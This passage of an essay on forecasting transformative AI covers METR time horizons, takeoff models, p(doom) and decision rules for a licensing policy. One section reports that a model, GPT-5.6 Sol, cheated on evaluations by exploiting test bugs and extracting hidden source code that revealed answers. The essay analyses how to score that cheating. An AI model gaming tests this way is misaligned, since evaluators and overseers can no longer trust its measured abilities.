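METR could reduce some of the error by collecting more data. It estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. Thomas Kwa, the original paper's lead author, wrote in a note for METR (2026) that he did not know whether the true value was 3.5 hours or 6.5. Small groups of tasks can also have a large effect on the estimate. When METR (2026) reviewed its assumptions in March, removing the tasks that anyone can find online cut Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. METR suspects that this drop reflects chance more than cheating, since Anthropic said it had not trained on those tasks.

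More data will not correct errors caused by fitting a curve of the wrong shape. In the same review, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon as if it had passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, and the horizon fell from 12 hours to nine despite the better results. The original curve had to be shallow to account for occasional failures on very easy tasks, so it reached 50 per cent at a longer task length. Without those failures, the curve could fall more steeply. METR found that reasonable alternatives to its curve would lower recent 50 per cent horizons by up to 35 per cent, which is mostly within the published intervals.

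Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found a deeper problem with the shape of METR's curve, which assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. They instead estimated how difficulty changes with task length from data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, and found that it hardly rises between two minutes and 30 minutes. Moving from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than moving from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold gains on METR's chart. Their model also predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's. They do not dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, but they see no reason why a straight line should continue to hold for tasks longer than those in the present set.

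### When the measure stops tracking ability

A model can have the right curve and plenty of data and still fail because the thing it measures has come apart from the thing people care about. METR met this problem in June 2026 with GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI system that cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard setup. Cheating here means exploiting bugs in the test or using forbidden methods. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The horizon that METR (2026) calculated depends on how it scores such attempts:

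| Scoring of cheating attempts | 50 per cent horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| As failures (METR's usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Not reported |

METR considers none of these figures robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is about 4.6 doublings, which would take 18 months at a four-month doubling time or 32 months at a seven-month one. Sol had already passed the one-month horizon under the most generous scoring, but AI was still 16 to 27 months away from it under the strictest. Rerunning the tests would not settle this, because the dispute is about how to score cheating. An employer who wants honest work would count it as failure, while a security official might see the ability to defeat a test as the kind of ability to worry about.

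The test is also running out of hard tasks. Only five of its 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more, according to the news site The Decoder, and METR warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. The projections in the table above therefore start near the limit of what the test can reliably measure.

Critics doubt that the horizon tracked useful ability even before this. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that the tasks are contrived and that the human times come from a small, biased sample of METR's peers. Kwa and colleagues found that contractors took five to 18 times as long as regular maintainers to fix problems in METR's own code, so the length of a task depends heavily on who does it. METR also reports horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight. But an error that changes every horizon by the same factor leaves the doubling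 time unchanged, and Kwa and colleagues found similar trends on messier and tidier tasks. Errors that grow with time, such as cheating that becomes more common as systems improve, are a greater threat to the trend.

Trend models can also underestimate the pace of progress. One group of researchers measured how AI performs when it must answer without first reasoning in writing. Using data up to April 2026, they forecast that time horizons on this measure would exceed seven minutes by 2028. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* put OpenAI's next flagship model at roughly 15 to 40 minutes in 2026. That estimate is rough because Astra could complete nearly all the tasks, but even its lower limit of eight minutes is above the seven forecast for 2028.

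### Models of research and growth

Structural models try to explain why a trend should continue, speed up or stop. Most descend from a draft report on "biological anchors" that Ajeya Cotra wrote for Open Philanthropy in 2020. Cotra asked how much computation it would take to train a transformative system with the methods of the time, and took her range of answers from biology. A low anchor was the computation that a human brain performs while growing up, about 10²⁴ operations. The highest was all the computation that animals' nervous systems performed during evolution, about 10⁴¹. She then projected the year in which

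spending × operations per dollar × efficiency of algorithms ≥ operations required.

"Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors", Ajeya Cotra's 2020 report, gave a median of about 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI. It compared the computation developers could afford with the computation needed to train such a system. Modellers can estimate what developers could afford by extending past trends, though not with certainty. The estimate of the computation needed is weaker, because the biological anchors it rests on are up to 17 orders of magnitude apart and nobody had shown that training an AI system resembles growing a brain.

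Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model keeps Cotra's approach to estimating the computation required and adds economics. *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* explains that the model draws on earlier models of automation to estimate how long the economy would take to go from partial to total automation. In the model, AI takes over some tasks, including research, which speeds up work on chips and algorithms, and better chips and algorithms let AI take over more tasks. GATE, which Epoch AI published in 2025, models a similar loop across the whole economy, with investors deciding how much to spend on computing power. Both models depend on a guess about how much computation it would take to automate every task.

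The AI Futures Model starts from METR's horizons instead of the brain. The December 2025 version extends the horizon trend to a level at which AI could do all of a leading company's coding, allowing for changes in staff, computing power and automation. It then simulates improvement in "research taste", the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The model has 33 parameters, many of them intuitive guesses. One sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes, as the 10 per cent did in the calculation above. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) reports that changing this parameter alone can move the forecast arrival of an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

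Kwa, who wrote that note, proposed a model with eight parameters that does without time horizons. Its central equation gives the rate at which the efficiency of AI software, *S*, improves:

dS/dt = (L / (1 − f))^α × C^ζ × S^(1 − β)

Here *L* is the number of human researchers, *C* is computing power and *f* is the share of research tasks that AI can do. People work only on the remaining tasks, so when *f* rises from 0.5 to 0.9, each remaining task gets five times as much human labour. The exponent α is well below 1 because extra labour has diminishing returns. If α is 0.2, a fivefold increase in labour multiplies the rate of progress by only 5^0.2 ≈ 1.4. A larger β means that improvements get harder to find as software gets better. A second equation makes *f* rise along an S-shaped curve as *C* × *S* grows, so better software lets AI do more of the research, which speeds up further progress.

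With Kwa's inputs, the median date for automating 99 per cent of AI research is 2032. He built the model in about 15 hours and calls its parameter values educated guesses. He wanted to test it on the years before 2026, but thought this probably impossible because AI did so little of the research before 2025. As a result, the feedback that drives the forecast has less historical evidence to support it than any other part of the model.

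### Model output is not yet a probability

Modellers usually deal with uncertain parameters by drawing many sets of values and running the model on each. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* does this 10,000 times with Davidson's model. All 10,000 runs use the same equations. If transformative AI arrives by 2035 in 6,000 of them, the probability that it arrives by then is not necessarily 60 per cent, because the runs do not account for the chance that the equations are wrong.

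*Laplace's Demon and the Adventures of His Apprentices* (Roman Frigg, Seamus Bradley and colleagues, 2014) shows how badly a small structural error in a model can distort its forecasts. In its example, a modeller predicts a fish population with an equation that is very nearly right. She allows for errors in her count by starting from a range of populations, and calculates probabilities for later dates. After only a few steps, these can be far from the probabilities that the true equation gives, and if she offers bets at her own odds she is likely to go bankrupt. *The Adventures of Climate Science in the Sweet Land of Idle Arguments* (Eric Winsberg and William Mark Goodwin, 2016) replies that an example built on chaotic equations does not show that small structural errors ruin forecasts in general. The objection is fair, and the growth equations in AI models are mostly smoother than the fish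 model. But the structural doubts about AI are not small. Even the mild change of 10 per cent per doubling moved the fourteenth doubling by several years.

Erica Thompson and Leonard Smith's *Escape from Model-Land* (2019) describes two ways out of "model-land", their name for the world inside a model. A forecaster can test the model repeatedly against new outcomes, as meteorologists do, or experts can judge how well the model represents the world and how likely it is to mislead. Forecasters can't yet test models of transformative AI repeatedly in this way. METR relied on expert judgment for Sol. It set aside all three horizons and used other test scores and the long-run trend to judge that Sol was not far beyond other leading systems.

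Such a judgement turns a single probability into a range. Suppose a model gives the Early world a probability of 0.5, as the short forecast does, and its makers see a 30 per cent chance that the model is badly wrong. If they have no idea what would happen in that case, they can say only that the probability lies between 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35 and 0.35 + 0.3 = 0.65. The same doubt about the long forecast turns its 0.1 into a range from 0.07 to 0.37. The two forecasts, which looked opposed, now overlap slightly, between 0.35 and 0.37.

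### What models can do without precise probabilities

Defenders of modelling can accept most of this, because a model may be useful without giving a trustworthy percentage. For example, it can put a bound on the effect of an error. If every measured horizon were wrong by a factor of ten, a forecast based on a steady trend would shift by only log₂(10) ≈ 3.3 doublings, or 13 months at the faster rate and 23 at the slower. Such a mistake could ruin a plan for next year but would hardly affect the case for training regulators over the next decade. This is why Kwa and colleagues trust the slope more than any single point.

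Researchers can also check a model for mistakes, which they cannot do with a minister's hunch that AGI is five years away. METR discovered that a statistical setting had inflated some recent horizon estimates by up to 20 per cent, and corrected it in March 2026. Nguyen and Fithian could refit the curves because METR publishes its data.

A model can also show which disagreements deserve attention. In Kwa's simple model, the forecast date depends mostly on how fast software improvements get harder to find and how readily better AI leads to more automation. The relative importance of labour and computing power has little effect. Researchers who want a better forecast therefore know which two quantities to measure first.

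METR goes further and suggests that any reasonable model will predict superhuman AI researchers before 2036, unless progress stalls or somebody deliberately slows it. This narrows the possible dates less than it seems to, because much of the disagreement between sceptics and believers is about whether progress will stall, and some governments are considering deliberate slowing. The claim is more useful for challenging sceptics to say which assumption they reject.

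### The comparison with climate models

Sarma and colleagues want influential models of AI progress to face scrutiny comparable to that in climate modelling. Climate scientists also project decades ahead to conditions without a modern precedent, and governments base expensive policies on the results. But governments have grounds for trusting climate models that they lack for models of AI progress.

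Dozens of research groups build climate models. The groups share some code and ideas, so their models' errors are not fully independent, but they can compare many separately developed models on the same inputs. The AI models are much more closely related. Davidson built on Cotra, and Kwa simplified the AI Futures Model. Agreement between Kwa's model and the original shows only that the result still holds after simplification.

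Climate models also rest on physics that scientists have tested in other settings, such as the conservation of energy and how gases absorb radiation. Scientists have no comparably tested theory of how much computation it takes to automate a profession. Scaling laws come closest, but they describe performance in training, not usefulness in a laboratory or an office.

Climate models and models of AI progress also differ in their record of testing. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) compares 17 projections of global temperature, published between 1970 and 2007, with what later happened. Ten matched, and 14 did after adjustment for differences between the emissions and other influences that the modellers had assumed and those that occurred. The adjusted comparison tests the physics separately from guesses about human behaviour. Researchers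 could test AI models in the same way, by entering the actual growth in computing power and checking whether the predicted abilities followed. They will need years of data before they can test predictions about the automation of research.

Even so, philosophers have criticised climate scientists for claiming too much. Frigg, Smith and David Stainforth objected to British projections that gave probabilities for local weather as far ahead as the 2080s. They accepted that greenhouse gases are warming the world, but doubted that the models could support such detail. Giving a probability for transformative AI in a particular year requires at least as much precision, and models of AI progress are far less well supported than climate models.

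### How much evidence is enough

No model will remove all of these doubts before governments have to act, so somebody must decide how much evidence is enough. In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that this depends on how bad a mistake would be. People rightly demand more evidence that a drug contains no deadly poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk".

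The invented example shows the effect when the Middle world is left out. Licensing scores 70 points less than waiting in the Late world, and waiting scores 60 points less than licensing in the Early world. A minister who weighs these losses by their probabilities should license only if the chance of the Early world exceeds 70 / (70 + 60) ≈ 0.54. If she thinks an early disaster would be twice as bad, the threshold falls to 70 / (70 + 120) ≈ 0.37, even though the evidence about AI is the same.

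Richard Jeffrey objected in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject anything, because they can report probabilities and let others weigh the consequences. METR came close to doing this when it published three horizons for Sol instead of one. But Heather Douglas, in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000), pointed out that scientists face such choices long before they reach a final probability, for instance when they classify unclear data. Modellers of AI progress must decide how to score cheating, which tasks to include and what curve to fit, and they cannot publish a separate forecast for every combination.

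Modelers often call a careful assumption "conservative". Kwa calls his assumptions deliberately conservative because they mostly make AI arrive later. For example, he rules out complete automation and horizons that grow faster than exponentially. These assumptions suit a reader who is worried about acting on a false alarm. A minister who is more worried about having no licensing law when she needs one would call the opposite assumptions conservative, and with those the same model would give an earlier date.

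## What a plan needs besides a forecast

Suppose the modellers settled their arguments and gave the invented government a single arrival forecast that every minister accepted. The ministers could still disagree about licensing, because the forecast is only one of the premises that the case for a licensing law needs. With the others written in, the argument looks like this:

1. Transformative AI will probably arrive by year X.
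2. The government has certain actions available, and plan Y is one of them.
3. Plan Y would lead to certain outcomes, and each alternative would lead to others.
4. The outcomes of plan Y are better, on balance, than those of the alternatives.
5. The risks that remain under plan Y are acceptable.
6. The government can give the people whom plan Y binds reasons that they can examine.
7. Therefore the government should adopt plan Y.

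Anyone who accepts the first six lines has little room to reject the seventh, but agreement about the date settles only the first.

### Options and their effects

Two ministers can both expect transformative AI within five years and still disagree about whether strict licensing is feasible. One believes the state can hire engineers who are able to judge licence applications. The other has watched AI companies hire away every such engineer in her ministry, and expects officials to approve applications they do not understand. She would rather wait than pass a law that reassures the public without protecting it.

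A government may not know what its options are. Nordström (2021), in *AI under great uncertainty*, argues that without a clear definition of AI, officials cannot determine what the problem includes or list their options, and that more facts about the world will not necessarily help. She writes about narrower AI systems in public services, but transformative AI is no easier to define.

A forecast can also be accurate but predict the wrong quantity. *The problem with P(doom)* (Harford, 2026) retells a story about a large maker of mainframe computers whose planners carefully forecast world demand for computing power but did not think seriously about which machines would supply it. The forecast may have been perfectly accurate and still not have helped the company choose between mainframes and laptops. A minister with a reliable date for transformative AI would have a similar problem if she did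 not know who would be running it, because a licensing agency could keep track of five companies but not of everyone with a laptop.

The premise about outcomes is a conditional forecast. Two ministers may both give the Early world a 50 per cent chance. One thinks licensing would cut the chance of a serious disaster in that world from 20 per cent to 5. The other thinks licensing would raise it to 25 per cent, because developers would move to a country without inspectors. More evidence about the arrival date would not narrow their disagreement. Sarma and colleagues think decision-makers have made so little use of forecasts partly because knowing only that an event has a 20 per cent chance gives them little idea whether a given action would change that chance. The researchers want forecasters to estimate how timelines would shift under different investments or diplomatic agreements.

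Such questions need careful wording. Suppose a platform asks, "How likely is an AI disaster if parliament passes the licensing law?" Parliaments tend to pass such laws after something frightening has happened, so the law's passage is also a sign of danger. In this invented case a frightening incident is as likely as not:

| | Disaster without the law | Disaster with the law | Chance that parliament passes the law |
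|---|---:|---:|---:|
| After a frightening incident | 30% | 20% | 80% |
| No such incident | 10% | 5% | 20% |

The law reduces the chance of disaster in both rows. But four in five of the futures with the law also contain an incident, so the chance of disaster in those futures is 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 per cent. In the futures without the law it is 0.2 × 30 + 0.8 × 10 = 14 per cent. Correct forecasts on the platform's question would therefore make a useful law look harmful. The minister needs to know the chance of disaster if she decides on the law regardless of incidents, which is 12.5 per cent with the law and 20 per cent without it.

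Low forecasts of AI risk can mislead in the opposite direction. A reader commenting on Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* points out that some optimists have surely allowed for the possibility that governments will ban or curb AI. A minister who cites their figures to argue against regulation is using estimates that are low partly because they allow for regulation.

### Values, risk and reasons

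Ministers who agree about every effect of a policy may still rank the effects differently. In the invented example, the probability-weighted average scores under the short forecast are 57 for licensing and 38 for waiting. Suppose one minister thinks the scores omit the value of being free to publish an AI system without asking the state, and takes 20 points off licensing in every world. Licensing now averages 37, so she prefers waiting by one point, even though her beliefs about AI have not changed.

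Sarma and colleagues explain why the harm from regulating too early is easy to miss. If transformative AI arrives and the state is unprepared, the harm is vivid and people know whom to blame. The harm from early regulation is spread thinly, for example across start-ups that cannot afford lawyers and research that nobody begins. However, money spent early on technical staff and on testing AI systems is not wasted if the technology comes late, so the cost of a false alarm depends on what the government has bought.

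People who agree about everything so far may still choose different policies because they tolerate different levels of risk. Suppose two ministers both trust the long forecast, under which waiting averages 70 and licensing 37. One votes to wait. The other votes for licensing because they will not accept a one-in-ten chance of the Early world with no law in place, where the country scores 10. Hickman (2024), in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, holds that each policymaker must decide what level of risk is unacceptably high. Large differences between forecasts may hardly matter to someone with a low limit. Another of Hanania's readers thinks that a 2 per cent and a 17 per cent chance of human extinction call for much the same policy.

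The last premise, about reasons, applies because the plan comes from a government. It would not apply to a laboratory that delays its own product on a hunch. Suppose an AI company shows two ministers confidential test results that convince them both that the country needs licensing. One would pass the law immediately. The other refuses to shut down any business on evidence the owners cannot see or contest, and wants the company to publish the results first.

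### When a forecast seems to be enough

It may seem that people often act on a forecast alone. Meteorologists announce that a hurricane will probably strike a town tomorrow night, and the mayor orders an evacuation. Harford gives weather and traffic as cases where, with plenty of data, people can simply take the forecast and act on it. But the mayor's order relies on the same premises as a licensing law. As with the umbrella, hardly anybody disputes them:

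| Premise | Evacuating a coastal town | Licensing advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Options | The town has roads, buses and shelters | Officials may be unable to judge applications |
| Effects | People who leave escape the flood, and the storm does not react | Developers may comply, hide their work or move abroad |
| Values | Almost everyone puts lives above a few lost working days | People disagree about medicines, weapons and the freedom to publish |
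| Risk | A false alarm costs a few days | A false alarm may cost years of benefits |
| Reasons | Anyone can check the storm's track and the forecasters' record | Companies hold much of the evidence, and no forecaster has a record on this event |

We notice the premises as soon as one of them is in doubt. Two doctors at the town's hospital have read the same weather forecast but disagree about whether to move the patients in intensive care, some of whom may die if they are moved. One doctor thinks the building will withstand the storm and wants to keep them there. The other expects the generators to flood and wants to move them.

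Better forecasting alone would therefore not make AI policy as straightforward as an evacuation. Even if planners knew exactly when transformative AI would arrive, most of the entries in the right-hand column would not change.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A traffic forecast, unlike a hurricane forecast, can change the event it predicts. If a radio station predicts a jam on a bridge, some drivers stay away and the jam may never form. Social scientists call this effect reflexivity. For a while it seemed possible that reflexivity made correct public forecasts of human behaviour impossible in principle.

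Grunberg and Modigliani (1954), in *The Predictability of Social Events*, showed that it does not. Suppose that 900 cars would use the bridge if the radio predicted an empty road, and that every two cars added to the forecast keep one driver at home. If the radio announces *p* cars, the number that come is

f(p) = 900 − 0.5p.

If a forecaster announces 900 cars, only 450 come, but if the announcement is 600, exactly 600 come. A public forecast *p* is correct when *f*(*p*) = *p*, where *f*(*p*) is the number of cars that come after people react to the forecast. Mathematicians call such a number a fixed point.

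Some forecast must match the outcome that follows it if the outcome stays within known limits and people's reactions don't jump suddenly as the forecast changes. For a single quantity, this can be seen on a graph of the outcome against the forecast. At the lowest possible forecast the outcome cannot be lower than the forecast, and at the highest it cannot be higher, so an unbroken curve must somewhere meet the line where the two are equal. Grunberg and Modigliani used a theorem by the mathematician L. E. J. Brouwer that extends this result to many quantities.

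Sometimes no public forecast can be correct, because people react to it. If 900 drivers come whenever the forecast is 500 or less, and only 100 come when it is higher, any number announced will be wrong. In *On the predictability of economic events*, Jordan (1980) modeled a whole economy under uncertainty and found that a statistically correct public forecast may not exist unless the forecaster uses only a very narrow class of data. This is true even if the economy is otherwise well behaved.

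Even if the number exists, people may not be able to find it. The radio station could find it by trial and error. If it started by announcing 900 cars and then announced the previous day's count each day, 450 cars would come to the bridge on the first day, then 675, then about 563, and the counts would approach 600. Forecasters of transformative AI can't repeat and correct their forecast in this way, so they would have to know in advance how companies and governments will react.

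There may also be more than one correct forecast. Suppose that any forecast below ten years makes investors spend so heavily that transformative AI arrives in five years, while any longer forecast makes them so cautious that it arrives in 20. A published forecast of five years would come true, and so would one of 20. The government could not choose between them on accuracy, and its choice would help determine when transformative AI arrived. The case is artificial, but it shows why the first premise of the argument can depend on what the planners do.

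A policy can also invalidate a forecast. In 1976 the economist Robert Lucas criticised his colleagues for using relations estimated under one policy to predict the effects of another. Economists had observed, for example, that unemployment tended to be low when inflation was high. But if a government raised inflation to create jobs, workers would come to expect higher prices and ask for higher wages, and the relation would break down. METR's trend in task lengths comes from years when companies could train almost any system they liked. If parliament passed a licensing law, companies might rush to finish training before it took effect, or conceal what their systems could do.

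Lucas's remedy was to model the things that stay the same when policy changes, such as people's aims and the technology available to them, and to work out people's behaviour from these. An AI licensing law, for example, would probably leave the relation between computing power and an AI system's performance largely unchanged, but it could greatly change how much computing power companies buy. Epoch AI's GATE model, in which investors decide how much to spend, is closer to what Lucas asked for than a trend line fitted to past results.

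### Do short timelines speed up the race?

Some critics fear that forecasts of AGI arriving early help to bring it about. Investors hear that AGI is close and provide more money, and each company hurries because it expects its rivals to hurry. A government that justified licensing with a forecast that AGI would arrive soon might therefore worsen the problem it wanted to solve.

The best precedent is Moore's law. In the 1960s Gordon Moore, who later co-founded the chip maker Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Sarma and colleagues describe how this observation became a target. The American semiconductor industry used it as the baseline for a shared technology roadmap, and companies, investors and governments planned their spending around it. Moore himself called it "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy", since every firm knew that it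 would fall behind its competitors if it didn't keep up with that rate. The mechanism is well documented in this case, but engineers still had to find ways to make the components smaller, and a roadmap could not have kept the speed of airliners doubling for decades.

For AI the evidence is much weaker. Sarma and colleagues say that optimistic forecasts attract money and talent and may speed up development, but do not measure the effect. *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) examines statements by leading promoters of AGI and argues that vague promises about a distant future keep investors committed because nobody can check them yet. He calls the paper theoretical, and it does not estimate how much less companies would have raised without the promises. *From Prediction to Foresight* (Pérez-Ortiz, 2024) warns that even superforecasters' predictions could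 become self-fulfilling if they swayed markets and officials.

Spending on AI has risen while forecast dates have moved earlier, but this doesn't show that forecasts drive spending, because an impressive new system would cause both. A better test would use forecasts that changed for reasons unrelated to AI itself. The AI Futures Project moved its dates later in December 2025, largely because it had built a new forecasting model. If investors had become more cautious in the following weeks, that would be some evidence of such an effect.

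Forecasts that transformative AI will arrive soon may speed up the race to build it, but they may also frighten governments into restricting AI, which could delay it past the forecast date. It is reasonable to believe that short timelines have some influence on the race, but nobody yet knows how much. When the government estimates the outcomes of its plan, it should include the effect of its own announcements, with a wide margin of error.

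### Numbers for human extinction

Much of the public argument in 2026 has been about a different forecast, the probability that AI will kill everyone, known as p(doom). Harford reports that in September Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he put it above 10 per cent within the next decade. Harford also quotes the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who thought 10 per cent "not unreasonable" but added that nobody really knows how to make a sensible estimate. A government that accepted such a number would seem justified in making very drastic plans.

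In October 2026 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor reissued their essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024) because they thought the newer estimates were no more rigorous than the old ones. They object to governments using extinction probabilities. In a new preface they support forecasting in general and say that forecasters don't mean to mislead anyone. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel.

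A state that limits people's freedom has to explain why, whereas someone who offers odds on a horse race does not, because listeners can ignore the odds. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that a liberal democracy should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They give the example of a ban on releasing AI models openly, which would burden some people and companies far more than others. If the ban depends on a probability, someone must be able to explain where the probability came from.

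They see only three ways of doing this. One is to point to past cases, as insurers do, but no past case resembles extinction by AI closely enough. The industrial revolution and the extinction of animal species provide no information about whether people can build a superintelligent system or keep control of it. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal adds that even a count of deaths caused by AI so far would only cover present systems, whereas the worry is about future ones.

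The second way is to derive the number from a theory, as scientists can for asteroids. They have observed thousands of small impacts, from which they can extrapolate the frequency of large ones, and they can use physics to estimate how large an impact would have to be to ruin harvests worldwide. No comparable theory connects AI research to extinction.

That leaves personal judgement backed by a good record. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, AI experts' median estimate of extinction by AI before 2100 was 3 per cent, with a quarter of them at 0.25 per cent or below and a quarter at 12 per cent or above. The superforecasters' median was 0.38 per cent. A record of past forecasts can't show which group to believe, and Narayanan and Kapoor support this with a calculation comparing two forecasters. One always reports the true probability of an event, and the other does the same but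 never goes below 1 per cent. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred. On those events the usual logarithmic score separates them by about 0.01, so the average difference is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Luck makes scores vary far more than that, so it would take something like a hundred million forecasts to tell the two apart. Yet the cautious forecaster would put a one-in-a-million danger at 1 per cent, which is 10,000 times too high.

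Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should disregard these probabilities, reject restrictions on AI development, and choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They don't have the same objection to forecasts of milestones like economic effects, which forecasters can learn to predict and others can check.

### The case for using numbers anyway

Narayanan and Kapoor object to a state relying on these particular p(doom) estimates. Some defenders of p(doom) reply that probabilities make sense even for events that happen only once, as Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* argues. Narayanan and Kapoor largely agree with that general claim, so it does not answer their objection.

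Hickman, who worked at Metaculus, replies more effectively. Narayanan and Kapoor say the risk may be "negligible" and that restrictions would probably increase it. Hickman asks by how much, and points out that people who avoid numbers still rely on estimates but express them in vaguer words. When the intelligence analyst Richards Heuer asked 23 NATO officers what expressions of likelihood meant to them, their answers varied widely.

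Another advantage of numbers is that other people can catch mistakes in them, as one of Hickman's own examples happens to show. An imaginary sceptic puts the risk of extinction at one in a million and the chance of a huge AI-assisted cyberattack at 1 per cent. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk of extinction to one in a thousand. But a 1 per cent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk is already one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's original figure, so the three estimates contradict each other. The contradiction would have been hard to notice if the sceptic had said "negligible", "unlikely" and "worrying" instead.

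A stronger version of the reply is that every choice implies some weighting of the outcomes. Suppose that a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as a restriction, and that the restriction would halve the risk. For someone who weighs losses by their probability, the restriction is worthwhile if the risk exceeds 0.2 per cent. A minister who accepts these assumptions but rejects the restriction is acting as if the risk were lower than that, which is about half the superforecasters' median, even if she never states a probability.

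This is correct for people who weigh losses this way, but not everybody does. Ellsberg's players made definite choices that no set of probabilities could fit. A minister who rejects the restriction because she cannot explain it to the people it would bind may have no hidden estimate of the risk. Her decision still leaves the public exposed to whatever the risk is.

The other main reply starts from that exposure. Narayanan and Kapoor place the burden of proof on those who call for restrictions, because restrictions limit freedom. But if the danger is real, a company that builds a dangerous system imposes a risk on people who never agreed to it, and a state that waits allows this to happen. Those people could also ask for a justification, and the lack of a reliable forecast is not obviously one they would have to accept. One reader of the essay made the related point that if forecasts are too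 poor to support restrictions, they are also too poor to support the confident claim that restrictions are unnecessary. Policies should therefore be helpful whether the risk is high or negligible.

Narayanan and Kapoor can still answer that anyone can claim some activity might destroy the world, and a state that had to act on every such claim could forbid almost anything. They would not expect a government to prepare for aliens because two professors said there was an 80 per cent chance of a landing. Hegemon's *We're all going to die?*, by a political scientist who also thinks that p(doom) gives an illusion of precision, replies that such large consequences deserve discussion even if the odds are tiny. They do, but discussion does not compel anyone to act. The state needs some minimum of evidence that a danger is more than imaginable before it uses force.

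Harford describes a new project that looks for such evidence in smaller disasters. It asks AI forecasters to also predict events such as the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds. People can observe these events, which might be informative about larger ones. The forecasters put the chance that AI will kill about a tenth of humanity by 2050 at less than 5 per cent. The approach resembles studying small asteroid impacts to learn about large ones, although nobody yet has an equivalent of the physics that connects the two. The project would at least show whether the forecasters can predict the smaller disasters.

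Narayanan and Kapoor are right that no government should put 10 per cent, or 0.38 per cent, into a calculation as if it were a measurement. Their case against restrictions is less convincing. Supporters of a licensing law can argue for it without relying on p(doom), by citing evidence that anyone can examine, such as the AI-powered hack of Hugging Face's servers in 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that restrictions would increase the risk is also a conditional forecast about an unprecedented event, and they would have to defend it by the standards they apply to others. Their critics have shown that a decision to wait needs public reasons too, though this does not make any particular estimate more reliable.

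In the invented country, a minister who wants licensing will have to justify it to the owner of a small AI company that can't afford the procedure. If her only argument is that a group of forecasters gave the Early world a probability of 0.5, the owner can cite another group that gave it 0.1. She will do better if she can name the abilities that worry her, show the test results, and explain why the licence would help and a milder measure would not. A minister who prefers to wait should have an equally specific answer for the families of the people harmed in the first accident.

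## Rules for choosing when probabilities are disputed

To get from forecasts and scores to a policy, a minister needs a decision rule, which is a rule for choosing an action based on what she knows about the outcomes. Economists and philosophers have defended several. In the invented example, where strict licensing and waiting for demonstrated harm each do badly in one world, these rules lead to different policies even if every minister accepts the same table of scores.

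### Expected value

Under the most common rule, the government multiplies each score by its probability, adds up the results and chooses the policy with the highest total. If *s*(*a*, *w*) is the score of policy *a* in world *w*, and *p*(*w*) is the probability of that world, the expected value is

EV(a) = p(Early) × s(a, Early) + p(Middle) × s(a, Middle) + p(Late) × s(a, Late).

On the short forecast, licensing has an expected value of 0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 20 = 57, and waiting has 38. On the long forecast, licensing has 37 and waiting has 70.

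The ministers don't need an exact probability to choose between the policies. Licensing scores 60 points more than waiting in the Early world, 10 more in the Middle world and 70 fewer in the Late world, so it has the higher expected value when

60 × p(Early) + 10 × p(Middle) > 70 × p(Late).

Both forecasts give the Middle world a probability of 0.3. At that value, waiting is the better choice if the probability of the Early world is below 46/130, or about 0.35. (The earlier threshold of 0.54 was higher because that calculation left out the Middle world.) A planner therefore needs to know only whether the probability of the Early world is above or below 0.35. The two ways of combining the forecasts gave 0.25 and 0.3, so the government should wait in either case, and its advisers don't need to agree on which method is better.

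The usual defence of the rule is that a government makes many decisions and, if its probabilities are about right, will probably do best overall by choosing the option with the highest expected value each time. But transformative AI will arrive at most once, and the probabilities are in dispute. Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, quote the philosopher John Broome, who advises climate policymakers in this position to "do your best with probabilities and values" and keep to expected value. The main objection is that a policy may look best on the government's best guess but terrible on other probabilities that the evidence does not rule out. A government that gave the Early world a probability of 0.5 would choose licensing, which is 33 points worse than waiting if the long forecast is right.

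### What a better forecast is worth

Expected value also gives a limit on what the government should pay for better forecasts. Suppose it could learn for certain which world was coming before it had to choose. It would license in the Early and Middle worlds, scoring 70 and 60, and wait in the Late world, scoring 90. On the short forecast, the expected value of choosing with this knowledge is

0.5 × 70 + 0.3 × 60 + 0.2 × 90 = 71,

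which is 14 points more than the 57 that licensing gives without it. On the long forecast it is 79, only nine points more than waiting. Ministers who disagree about the forecasts can therefore agree to buy a perfect one if it costs less than nine points. A minister who gives the two forecasts equal weight has more to gain. She expects 54 points from waiting and 75 with perfect knowledge, so the knowledge is worth 21 points to her.

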